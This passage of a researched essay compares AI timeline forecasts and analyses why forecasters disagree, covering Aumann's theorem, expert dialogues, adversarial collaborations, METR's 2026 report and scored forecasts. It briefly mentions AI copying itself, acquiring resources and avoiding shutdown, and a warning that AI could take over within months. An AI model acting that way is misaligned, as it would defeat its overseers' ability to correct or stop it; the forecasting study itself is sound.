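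If better AI caused most of the acceleration, even better AI should increase the pace again. If the cause was a one-off change, such as a large shift of computing power towards experiments, the pace may level off. The dates in early and mid-2027 therefore depend more on METR's guess about that share than the later dates do, and outsiders are less able to check that guess than the rest of the evidence.

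The six dates also aren't independent, because most of the methods use Anthropic's test scores, its staff's estimates or its figures on automation. If Anthropic's progress is unusual, or its staff overestimate how much AI helps, several of the dates will be wrong in the same direction. The authors also had to judge how capable a Superhuman AI Researcher must be, just as they had earlier judged what horizon an Automated Coder would need.

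The February 2027 date comes from restricting the August model to futures that Kokotajlo had considered very unlikely. Fewer than one in 25 of his simulated futures had a speed-up as large as 1.7-fold. The world may happen to be in one of those futures. But the model may instead be wrong in some way that also affects its later predictions, and keeping only its fastest futures wouldn't correct that. METR's estimate of AI's contribution could also be too high.

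Lifland and colleagues looked for the fault in their model, but called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions. They published quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They warned that there might be modelling errors, but thought these very unlikely to overturn the main findings. Their forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027 again went beyond the calculations. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepted the direction of the change but put the chance somewhat below 50%. Lifland and colleagues gave estimates ranging from 35% to 65% for the chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks would arrive before 2028.

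## Why people who share the picture give different numbers

Lifland and his colleagues were up to 30 percentage points apart, even though they share a model, had all read the same METR report and were forecasting the same carefully defined milestone. Differences in wording explain many of the gaps between published forecasts, but probably not this one. According to a well-known theorem, ideally rational people who start from the same assumptions can't knowingly disagree.

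### Aumann's theorem

In his 1976 paper "Agreeing to Disagree", the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same prior, meaning the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. Each then sees different evidence and updates by Bayes' rule. Aumann proved that if their new probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that each person knows the other's number, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on without end.

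Suppose there are two urns. Two-thirds of the balls in one are red and the rest are blue, and in the other it's the reverse. Someone chooses an urn by tossing a coin. Anna draws a ball from it in private, sees that it is red, and puts it back. She now thinks there is a 67% chance that this is the mostly red urn. Ben then privately draws a blue ball from the same urn, so he thinks the chance is 33%. When they tell each other their numbers, each can work out what the other drew. The two draws cancel out, so both move to 50%.

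A single exchange of numbers isn't always enough to reach agreement, because different observations can lead to the same number. In 1982 the economists John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed that if there are finitely many possibilities, two such people who keep announcing their updated numbers will agree after a limited number of rounds.

Secret information can't justify a lasting disagreement. An AI company employee who has seen unreleased models and gives AGI an 80% chance reveals some of what they know by giving that number. Outsiders who don't move towards 80% must think the employee started from a bad prior, reasons badly or isn't being honest.

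AI forecasters don't meet the theorem's conditions. They have no common prior, because AI has nothing like Anna and Ben's coin toss to set a starting probability. Even after studying the history of technology, Davidson thought the chance of AGI arriving in the first year of research could reasonably be anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100. The theorem also requires each person to be sure that the other updates without mistakes, but people do make mistakes. And forecasters seldom know one another's exact numbers for exactly the same event.

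People with different priors can give different probabilities even when they agree about the evidence. Suppose a sceptic gives a milestone a 5% chance of arriving by some date and an optimist gives it 50%. Several test results then come in, and both accept that each is four times as likely if the milestone will arrive by that date as if it won't.

| Results so far | Sceptic | Optimist | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
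| None | 5% | 50% | 45 points |
| One | 17% | 80% | 63 points |
| Two | 46% | 94% | 48 points |
| Three | 77% | 98% | 21 points |

The first result widens the gap, although they agree completely about what it means. The optimist's odds remain 19 times the sceptic's throughout.

They might also disagree about how strong the evidence is. If the sceptic thinks each result is only 1.5 times as likely when the milestone is near as when it isn't, perhaps because the tests are unlike real work, three results raise the sceptic's probability from 5% to only 15%.

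### Medians of 4, 13 and 40 years

In 2023 Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, invited Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil to a three-hour written dialogue, which he published as *AI Timelines*. All three had already spent at least hundreds of hours on the subject. Habryka asked them how long it would take before AI could replace 99% of the jobs that were then fully remote. Kokotajlo's median estimate was 4 years, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

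Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from the compute model in Cotra's 2020 report, which Davidson had extended to include AI's help with AI research, but Kokotajlo's estimate of the required computation was a few powers of ten lower. By then Cotra agreed with him that the most likely route was large language models plus a lot of tinkering. But she thought these models were poor at learning unfamiliar things from a few examples and behaved erratically when given strange inputs. Human brains evolved for hunting on the savannah but can also run companies, whereas she expected the first AI that could replace an engineer to be more like a grizzly bear with an instinct for catching salmon. Training would make it excellent at coding, but it wouldn't learn other things nearly as well.

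Kokotajlo accepted much of this. He thought such an AI could still speed up research a great deal, because a large group of AI agents could notice its own mistakes and recover from them. He said he and Cotra seemed to "agree qualitatively but disagree quantitatively", and she thought that was basically right.

Their disagreement about quantity had a large effect on the date because of what they called the compute overhang, meaning that in 2023 companies could still scale up quickly just by spending more. Cotra expected this to last three or four years, until a training run cost tens of billions of dollars. After that, growth would depend on building more data centres and chip factories. She gave AI a 25% chance of being able to replace remote workers before the overhang ended, while Kokotajlo thought it was more likely than not.

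Suppose, as an invented example, that computation grows tenfold every two years for the next four years, and tenfold every six years after that. AI that needs 100 times today's computation would arrive in four years, and AI that needs 1,000 times would arrive in ten. Two people whose estimates of the computation needed differ by this factor of ten would therefore give dates six years apart.

Cotra said the gap between her 25% and Kokotajlo's 50% was "literally one bit of evidence", meaning evidence that doubles the odds. Strictly, going from 25% to 50% triples the odds, which takes about 1.6 bits. She said it's easy to pick up that much evidence somewhere and hard to argue about whether it's really worth one bit. Kokotajlo might have got his from working at OpenAI, and Cotra might have got hers from watching useful products arrive about two years later than she had expected.

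They also disagreed about how to allow for delays. Hofstadter's law is the writer Douglas Hofstadter's joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Cotra thought Kokotajlo's timetable left little room for delays, and Erdil thought the same about hers. Kokotajlo answered that people underestimate delays when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. His example was that people don't look at decades of steady improvement in computer chips and assume the rate will now halve. He had already doubled the wait in his fastest scenario, in which AGI arrived in 2025, to get his median of 2027.

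He was willing to add about three years for unexpected delays, but thought the others wanted to multiply the whole wait. The choice hardly matters for a four-year wait, which becomes seven years if you add three and eight if you double it. A 13-year wait becomes 16 years if you add three and 26 if you double it.

### Erdil's doubts about the model

Erdil also used the compute model and had worked on newer versions of it. He gave a 50% chance that in 30 years he would say Davidson's version had captured all or most of what mattered. If he had been sure of that, he said, he would have agreed with Cotra. But if the model was wrong in some important way, he saw no other clear path to AGI and would expect the sort of wait that makes sense for a technology that seems possible but that nobody has a concrete plan to build.

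The formula for weighting scenarios shows how long that wait must be. Assume, as a guess, that Cotra gave the milestone a 90% chance within 40 years. Erdil's median was also 40 years, so

0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × P = 50%

where P is his chance of the milestone within 40 years if the model is wrong. P comes to only 10%. If he had trusted the model 80% instead of 50%, and changed nothing else, his median would have been roughly 17 years. Most of the gap between him and Cotra therefore came from how far each of them trusted a model they both used.

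Cotra thought it deserved more trust. The idea that AI improves as computation grows, she argued, covers many possible routes, from language models to simulated evolution, and was nearly the only idea that had helped past forecasters predict when AI would start to get interesting. Her example was the roboticist Hans Moravec, who, as Erdil recalled, predicted in 1988 that AI would match the human brain by about 2010. Erdil didn't consider that forecast very good, because if AI reached that level around 2037, as Cotra's median implied, the wait would be about twice as long as Moravec had predicted.

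Erdil agreed that more computation would keep making AI more interesting. But he expected this even in worlds where computation alone could never produce AGI, so he considered recent progress weak evidence that it could. He also distrusted his ability to spot what a model leaves out. He had once considered Cotra's evolution anchor a solid upper limit, but later realised that it didn't account for the fact that people can exist only on a planet where evolution succeeded, however unlikely that success was. The correction turned out to be too small to matter, but he hadn't noticed at first that one was needed.

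When another participant asked why AGI would take another 30 years after 2030 instead of 3 or 300, Erdil said he was essentially giving the betting odds he would accept on intuition. He put a one-in-three chance on a wait of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance on more than 175. Intuition is weak support for these odds, but the compute model can't provide better support, because this part of his forecast covers what happens if the model fails.

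### Arguments for wild conclusions

Erdil also said he was generally sceptical of "arguments that imply wild conclusions". This scepticism mattered most for a second question, about when humanity or its descendants would use 1,000 times as much energy as in 2023. World energy use has grown only about 30-fold since 1800. Erdil thought someone could tell equally compelling stories in which the 1,000-fold increase did and didn't happen within 10 or 20 years, and he found it hard to judge between them.

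The other side replied that building models and debating them is a better way to judge whether a conclusion is true than asking how wild it sounds. Erdil compared his approach to that of a gambler who bets less than their own calculations would justify, because the market odds may reflect information they don't have.

His rule amounts to a low prior on dramatic change, and by following it he would have correctly rejected most predictions of imminent revolution. But the rule ignores the details of an argument, so it gives the same answer whether the argument is good or bad. Someone who followed it in 1750 would have dismissed the Industrial Revolution. How much weight the rule deserves depends on how often arguments like Cotra's turn out to be right, and there is no agreed list of past cases to count.

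### What would change their minds

All three agreed that it would be useful to watch whether AI could learn a skill very different from those it had been trained on. For example, an AI trained to pick up new platform games, puzzle adventures and visual novels might be able to play its first shooting game decently after an hour's practice. Erdil said that seeing this by 2025 would probably move him substantially towards the others' view. Cotra said it would bring her close to Kokotajlo's dates. It wasn't a crux for Kokotajlo, because he didn't think AI needed that ability to speed up research.

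Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario in six stages, and each of them gave the probability of AGI by 2027 that they would hold after each stage:

| Stage | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scenario begins | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1. Early 2024: a model better than GPT-4 can use a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
| 2. Late 2024: it becomes a popular general-purpose assistant | 65% | 37% | 12% |
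| 3. Early 2025: a bigger model plays some games decently at the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4. Late 2025: millions treat AI as a co-worker, and AI researchers are said to be twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5. Early 2026: AI does nearly all the AI research at one company | 95% | 87% | 95% |
| 6. Late 2026: superintelligent AGI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Converting these probabilities to odds separates the effect of the evidence from the effect of the starting points. By the end of stage 4, Kokotajlo's odds would have grown 9-fold, Cotra's 12-fold and Erdil's about 7-fold. They would have changed their odds by similar factors in response to two years of news, but their probabilities would be 90%, 75% and 30% because they started so far apart.

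Stage 5, by contrast, would roughly double Kokotajlo's and Cotra's odds but multiply Erdil's by 44. Erdil explained that if AI was doing basically all the work of running an AI company, AGI had almost certainly arrived already. If it could do only the research, he might raise his 30% slightly or not at all. So his reaction to AI automating AI research, the event Kokotajlo considers most important, depended on how he read one sentence.

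One participant warned that the stages were too vague to tell later whether they had happened. Kokotajlo has since explained that the scenario was a thought experiment and that its timeline was about a year earlier than his own median forecast.

### How the three moved afterwards

None of them announced a new median at the end of the dialogue, but in early 2025 they added comments on how their views had changed over the following year. Cotra's timeline had shortened substantially, mainly because AI's performance on programming tasks that take people a few hours had improved about twice as fast as she expected. Erdil now expected remote jobs to be automated in 30 years rather than 40. AI had progressed two or three times as fast as he expected in mathematics and revenue, but he thought its ability to stay coherent over long tasks and act independently was only roughly on trend. Kokotajlo still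 gave 2027.

Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about how much the lack of really useful AI assistants in 2024 should affect their timelines. Cotra had expected to have an assistant by then that could book her flights and do her shopping. Most people expect a technology to become slightly useful and then very useful long before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so she took the missing assistants as some evidence for later dates. She said that if they had arrived, her timeline would have matched his. Kokotajlo had never expected really useful assistants more than a year or two before superintelligence, so he took their absence as much weaker evidence.

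Cotra said she now deferred heavily to Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research and to engineers like him, who understood the arguments she cared about and had more experience of using the latest models. She gave less weight to AI company employees. They had the most experience, but she didn't think they considered the arguments as rigorously, and some had predicted AGI between 2020 and 2025. She knew their numbers and had reasons not to adopt them, which is roughly how people can disagree despite Aumann's theorem.

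By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved later, to December 2030, according to the AI Futures Project. Erdil's median for the automation of remote work was by then 2045. The gap had shrunk from 36 years to about 15, although they were no longer forecasting quite the same milestone.

### Two colleagues, twenty years apart

People who work with the same data every day can be nearly as far apart. Grilo (2025), in *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*, shares a podcast in which Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both then researchers at Epoch AI, tried to work out why they disagreed. The milestone they chose was GDP growth of more than 5% a year for a couple of years in a row. Erdil's median was about 35 years away. He guessed that Barnett would say 15 or 20 years, but Barnett said 10 to 15.

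Barnett was less comfortable giving a median date for growth of 30% a year. Even if AI could do everything as well as people and was fairly cheap to run, he wasn't sure the economy would grow that fast. Such a forecast combines a view about AI with a view about economics, so two people could agree on when AI will match human workers and still give dates for 30% growth that are decades apart.

They also discussed whether AI will transform the economy mainly through brilliant artificial researchers or by automating ordinary work. Someone who expects the first can imagine a sudden change once AI is good enough at research, while someone who expects the second thinks AI must first become good at many things, including practical skills that are easy for people but hard for AI. Despite a 20-year difference in their forecasts, Erdil, Barnett and their colleague Tamay Besiroglu announced a company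 together weeks after the podcast. The long-term aim of the company, Mechanize, is to automate all work.

### What opponents agreed on

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argued that AI will change the world the way electricity and the internet did, over decades, as people and institutions learn to use it. That November, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement of common ground in the magazine *Asterisk*, though readers had often treated the two works as opposites.

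They agreed that AI will remain a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, and that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They accepted that it might not arrive this decade. They expected AI to master most existing benchmarks soon, but thought it might still regularly fail at mundane tasks. They also agreed that AI would be at least as important as the internet, that nobody had solved AI alignment, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad.

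Several of these points are conditional, and people can agree on a conditional probability while disagreeing about how likely the condition is. Suppose two people both think there is a 90% chance that the world will change beyond recognition within a few years of strong AGI. If one gives strong AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2030 and the other gives it 5%, their probabilities of dramatic change by that route soon after 2030 are 45% and 4.5%. The statement clarifies what the two groups still dispute, mainly whether strong AGI is near and how quickly AI can spread through the economy, but it doesn't bring their dates any closer.

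### Eight weeks of organised argument

The Forecasting Research Institute has made the most systematic attempt to find out why people disagree about AI. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out what divides them. The researchers recruited 22 people in 2023. The 11 "skeptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. The 11 "concerned" participants were all experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and by people in the effective altruism movement. The project was about the risk of human extinction, but the two groups also disagreed about timing.

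For eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts and argued online and by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity wouldn't recover for at least a million years.

The skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, though the skeptics may not have caused that fall. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them attributed this to the attention that politicians and the public had started paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

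Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have caused the disagreement. Rosenberg and colleagues therefore asked whether the groups expected different things to happen in the next few years. The participants proposed questions, or cruxes, that people could settle by 2030, and estimated how each answer would change their forecasts. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The researchers expected the answer, on average, to shrink the gap between a typical skeptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

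It is harder for a question to close a gap than it may seem. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 1%, and both see a 20% chance that evaluators will find dangerous abilities by 2030. If they do, the estimates become 40% and 5%, and if they don't, 21.25% and 0%. The gap is then either 35 points or 21.25, and on average it is

0.2 × 35 + 0.8 × 21.25 = 24 points

which is exactly where it started. If two people agree on how likely each answer is, they can't expect the answer to bring them closer on average. This is because their present estimates are already averages over the possible answers.

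A useful crux therefore has to be something people disagree about and whose outcome would change their forecasts. Suppose the worried person gives the discovery a 60% chance and would move their forecast to 35% if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. The other person gives the discovery a 10% chance and would move to 5.5% if it happens and 0.5% if it doesn't. An observer who gives it a 35% chance, halfway between theirs, would expect the gap between their forecasts to shrink from 24 points to 16.5. The participants found few short-term questions like this. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, experts and superforecasters had also often agreed about short-term AI progress while disagreeing about extinction.

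The cruxes that mattered most to one group usually mattered little to the other. The concerned group cared more about progress in alignment research, while the skeptics cared more about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power. Neither AI's near-term effect on the economy nor progress in many of its abilities was a strong crux. But both groups found it highly informative whether their own peers would change their minds. This suggests that people do move towards others' numbers, as one would expect from Aumann's theorem, but mainly towards the numbers of people they already trust.

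The groups agreed more about the long term. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The skeptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a huge fall in population or widespread misery within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. But the groups disagreed widely about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The concerned group's median answer was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450.

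Rosenberg and colleagues trace much of this disagreement to different starting assumptions. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The skeptics also gave little weight to theoretical arguments with many steps, much as Erdil does to wild conclusions. Eight weeks of argument hardly changed these assumptions, which work like priors.

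The study was small, and the institute chose participants because they disagreed strongly, so the study can't show how most people would respond to arguments about AI. It also ended in May 2023. Participants who wanted real demonstrations before changing their minds have had three more years of evidence to consider.

### Similar numbers from opposed pictures

People can also give similar probabilities for very different reasons. In 2021 Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano held a long written debate about how suddenly AI would transform the world. Christiano expected a fairly smooth acceleration, in which the world economy would double over four years before it doubled in one. Yudkowsky thought AI might have only modest economic effects until shortly before it became overwhelmingly powerful.

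Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on. They eventually forecast whether an AI would win a gold medal by 2025 at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. Christiano put the chance below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Both thought it unlikely, although they disagreed about nearly everything that would follow from AI becoming that capable.

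Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. Someone who had been undecided between the two men should have moved from 50% to about 67% in Yudkowsky's favour, because his probability was twice Christiano's. If AI had failed, they should have moved only to 52% in Christiano's favour. Either result would have been weak evidence about how suddenly AI will transform the economy. Yudkowsky's picture was mostly about what happens once AI can do research as well as people, so it gave him little reason to expect any particular result in a school mathematics contest four years later.

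Two people who give the same probability may therefore respond differently to the same news. One might give AGI by 2035 a 30% chance because they think progress is steady but slow. The other might also say 30%, but because they think a necessary breakthrough could come at any time. After a year of steady progress without a breakthrough, their numbers would differ.

### November 2026: one report, many updates

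METR's report on Anthropic gave forecasters an unusual test, because so many of them responded to it within three weeks. Besides Lifland and his colleagues, those who moved or restated their dates included:

- Sentinel, a group of forecasters that watches for global catastrophes, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, as Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports. That removes more than half of the remaining wait.
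- Christiano, the advocate of smooth acceleration, warned that AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause, according to Mowshowitz.
- Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, now expects superintelligence by 2030.
- Mowshowitz himself put a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, even without a deliberate slowdown.
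- Karthik Tadepalli, who had written an explanation of METR's report that largely accepted its findings, said he didn't expect superintelligence in 2027.

Some of the variation comes from what people had expected beforehand. Mowshowitz thought many of the updates were people catching up with evidence they should have acted on months earlier. He asked what else they had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what the company had been saying about its own pace. Someone who believed those statements and was already worried had little reason to change their estimate in November, while someone who had dismissed them as marketing had to change it a lot. A large update can therefore show that a forecaster was previously too sceptical.

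Tadepalli accepts much of the evidence but disputes what follows from it. METR studied how far AI is speeding up AI research. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a Superhuman AI Researcher to AI that beats top experts at virtually everything as more AI research, so it counts evidence about the first milestone as evidence about the second. People with long timelines usually reject that link because they think the second step may have to wait for something outside the AI company, such as data from other fields. Tadepalli finds this plausible but hasn't made up his mind, and argues only that METR's report can't settle the question.

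An invented calculation shows how much the link matters. Suppose METR's report raises two people's chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 from 15% to 60%. One of them thinks there is an 80% chance that AI better than top experts at everything would follow before the end of that year, and the other puts this at 20%:

| Chance that the second milestone follows in 2027 | Second milestone by the end of 2027, before the report | After the report |
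|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 48% |
| 20% | 3% | 12% |

Both multiply their forecast by four, but one now thinks superintelligence in 2027 is about as likely as not, while the other still thinks it improbable. More data on Anthropic's research speed wouldn't bring their forecasts closer. They would learn more from seeing whether AI that excels at AI research quickly becomes as good at work where data is scarce and results are hard to check. Cotra and Erdil were waiting for much the same evidence in 2023, when they asked whether AI could learn skills far from its training.

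Mowshowitz expects the second milestone to follow the first quickly, because AI that can do AI research can build better AI. His forecast is lower than the AI Futures Project's mainly because he is less sure about the first milestone. He and Tadepalli both think the project has gone too far, but they would react differently if a Superhuman AI Researcher appeared next summer.

Trust matters here too. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic removed was open to several interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to put it together. Outsiders have METR's conclusions without most of the evidence behind them, much as Ben had Anna's number without seeing her ball. Ben could work out exactly what Anna had seen because he knew her prior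 and was sure she had calculated correctly. But forecasters have to decide how much weight to give METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

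## What scored forecasts show about who was closer

People can decide how far to trust a forecaster by checking how earlier forecasts by that person turned out. This requires a scoring rule, because a 70% forecast is neither right nor wrong when the event happens.

### Two ways to score a probability

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known rule in 1950, for weather forecasts. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome:

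Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

The squaring gives people a reason to be honest. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If they exaggerate and say 100%, it is 0.30, which is worse. Without the squaring, the honest answer would score 0.42 on average and the exaggeration 0.30, so exaggerating would give the better score.

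The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It also rewards honesty, and scores closer to zero are better. The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most for very confident forecasts. If an event happens, forecasts of 10% and 1% get fairly close Brier scores of 0.81 and 0.98, but logarithmic scores of −2.3 and −4.6. A forecast of 0% would get a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

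A gave AI that can do every remote job a 50.5% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, and B gave it 18.5%. Their possible scores are:

| | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | A's log score | B's log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It arrives | 0.245 | 0.664 | −0.68 | −1.69 |
| It doesn't | 0.255 | 0.034 | −0.70 | −0.20 |

B's score depends more on the outcome than A's does, because A's forecast is close to 50%. But neither outcome would be strong evidence about who had the right probability. A gave arrival a 50.5% chance and B gave it 18.5%, so arrival would favour A by 2.7 to 1. Non-arrival would favour B by 81.5 to 49.5, or 1.6 to 1. Someone who had thought A and B equally likely to be right should move to 73% for A after arrival, or 62% for B after non-arrival. To reach odds of 20 to 1, an observer would need the answers to about a dozen independent questions like this one.

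### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute has the largest set of scored forecasts about AI from before ChatGPT. In 2022 it brought together 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast threats to humanity, and 38 of its 172 questions had answers by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had put on what AI then achieved:

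| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Multiplying the four ratios gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts, but this is valid only if the questions are independent. They aren't, because anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to be wrong about all four. If the four questions together count as a single test of how well each group judged language models, the odds are more like 3 to 1.

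The experts' advantage also disappeared on other subjects. Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. The experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public.

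Neither group's typical member beat the simple methods of assuming that nothing would change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that many of the questions suited those methods because they were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

The next test was a survey of 421 people who mostly expected AI to advance quickly. Half of them thought machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened:

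| Measure | When they forecast | Forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 55% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 41% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
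| Americans naming technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The FrontierMath forecast is less impressive than it looks. Dean and Lifland (2025) note in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The model raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so people who answered after the announcement had much less of the increase left to predict.

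The revenue forecast was the furthest off. The starting figure in the survey was out of date, but the forecast would have been too low even with the correct one, $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to about $19 billion at most, but it grew almost fivefold.

The LEAP panel predicted even slower progress. Todd, who wrote 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, joined the panel in August 2025 and has compared its forecasts and his own with what happened. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath at the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, and AI passed that score a year early. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of difficult programming, he predicted a score of 23% by the end of 2026, again well above average, and AI reached 53% by the end of 2025.

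In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters came closer, predicting that AI would score at least 60% on the hard LiveCodeBench Pro problems by 2030. AI achieved a score only slightly below that within months.

In April 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of the year, starting from 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. The Forecasting Research Institute says METR published a measurement of 3.1 hours on 8 May, while the survey was still open. Todd had predicted about 6 hours. The median expert didn't expect AI to handle eight-hour tasks until 2030. At the old rate of one doubling every seven months, the time horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to eight by early 2027.

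The superforecasters also underestimated revenue. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Here Todd may have guessed too high, with a median of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year.

Three of the five formal forecasts he has checked were within his stated range, and two were much too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast a point halfway between the faster and slower trends. He also misread low benchmark scores. A rise from 2% to 4% is a doubling, though it may look trivial, and the equivalent rise from 10% is to about 20%, not 12%.

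Todd chose which forecasts to compare, and most of them are about technical progress, where the panel did badly. But Epoch AI and the institute separately published the FrontierMath result for the end of 2025 and the May time horizon, so those two figures don't depend on his account.

### Thirty years or two

The largest miss was the AI researchers' median forecast, in the December 2024 survey, that AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI Impacts surveyed 1,580 researchers in total (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*), but probably only a fraction of them answered this question. In the 2023 edition, each task went to around 250 people, according to Grace and colleagues.

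OpenAI's AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, in September 2026. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of them, followed in November, also with AI's help. The researchers had expected to wait about 30 years, but the wait lasted 21 months.

A late median doesn't rule out an early arrival. If a typical researcher who responded assumed the same chance every year, a median 30 years away implies about a 4% chance of arrival within the first 21 months. The constant yearly chance is a guess, but most plausible alternatives would also give a low number.

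Other forecasters were only a little better. Todd gave AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem by December 2027, which he calls "woefully off". He had expected a bigger gap between hard problems with known answers and problems that need a new idea. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. That forecast will get a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but spread evenly over 15 years it comes to only about 6% a year. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people who foresaw the breakthrough. Gary Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

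Another forecast may remain unsettled for years because of its wording. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) requires the AI to have worked independently and a peer-reviewed journal to have published the proof. In June 2026, the median forecast among its 17 forecasters was December 2035. If a journal takes three years to publish the proof, the solution will be dated 2029 even though AI solved the problem in 2026.

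The researchers' error is a good reason to distrust the late dates they gave for other intellectual work, especially where a computer or an expert can check the answer. It is much weaker evidence about physical work. The 2023 respondents thought it would take 17 years for AI to be able to wire a new house, and progress in mathematics is hardly evidence against that estimate.

### How *AI 2027* graded itself

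*AI 2027* described events month by month, which makes it unusually easy to check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the speed of real progress with the speed in their scenario. For example, the scenario had OpenAI's valuation reaching $500 billion in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. It actually took about six months, until October, so the pace was a third of what they predicted.

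Averaged across all categories, progress in 2025 ran at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. A preliminary look at newer data raised this estimate to about 75% in July 2026. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified were far behind. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but they reached 74.5%.

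The forecasters scored their own predictions, and some of their choices affect the results. When they averaged over individual predictions instead of categories, the mean was already 75% in February, and the median was 84%. METR's time horizon was either on pace or a third behind, depending on which of two curves counts as the prediction. There are two curves because the graph they originally published contained an error.

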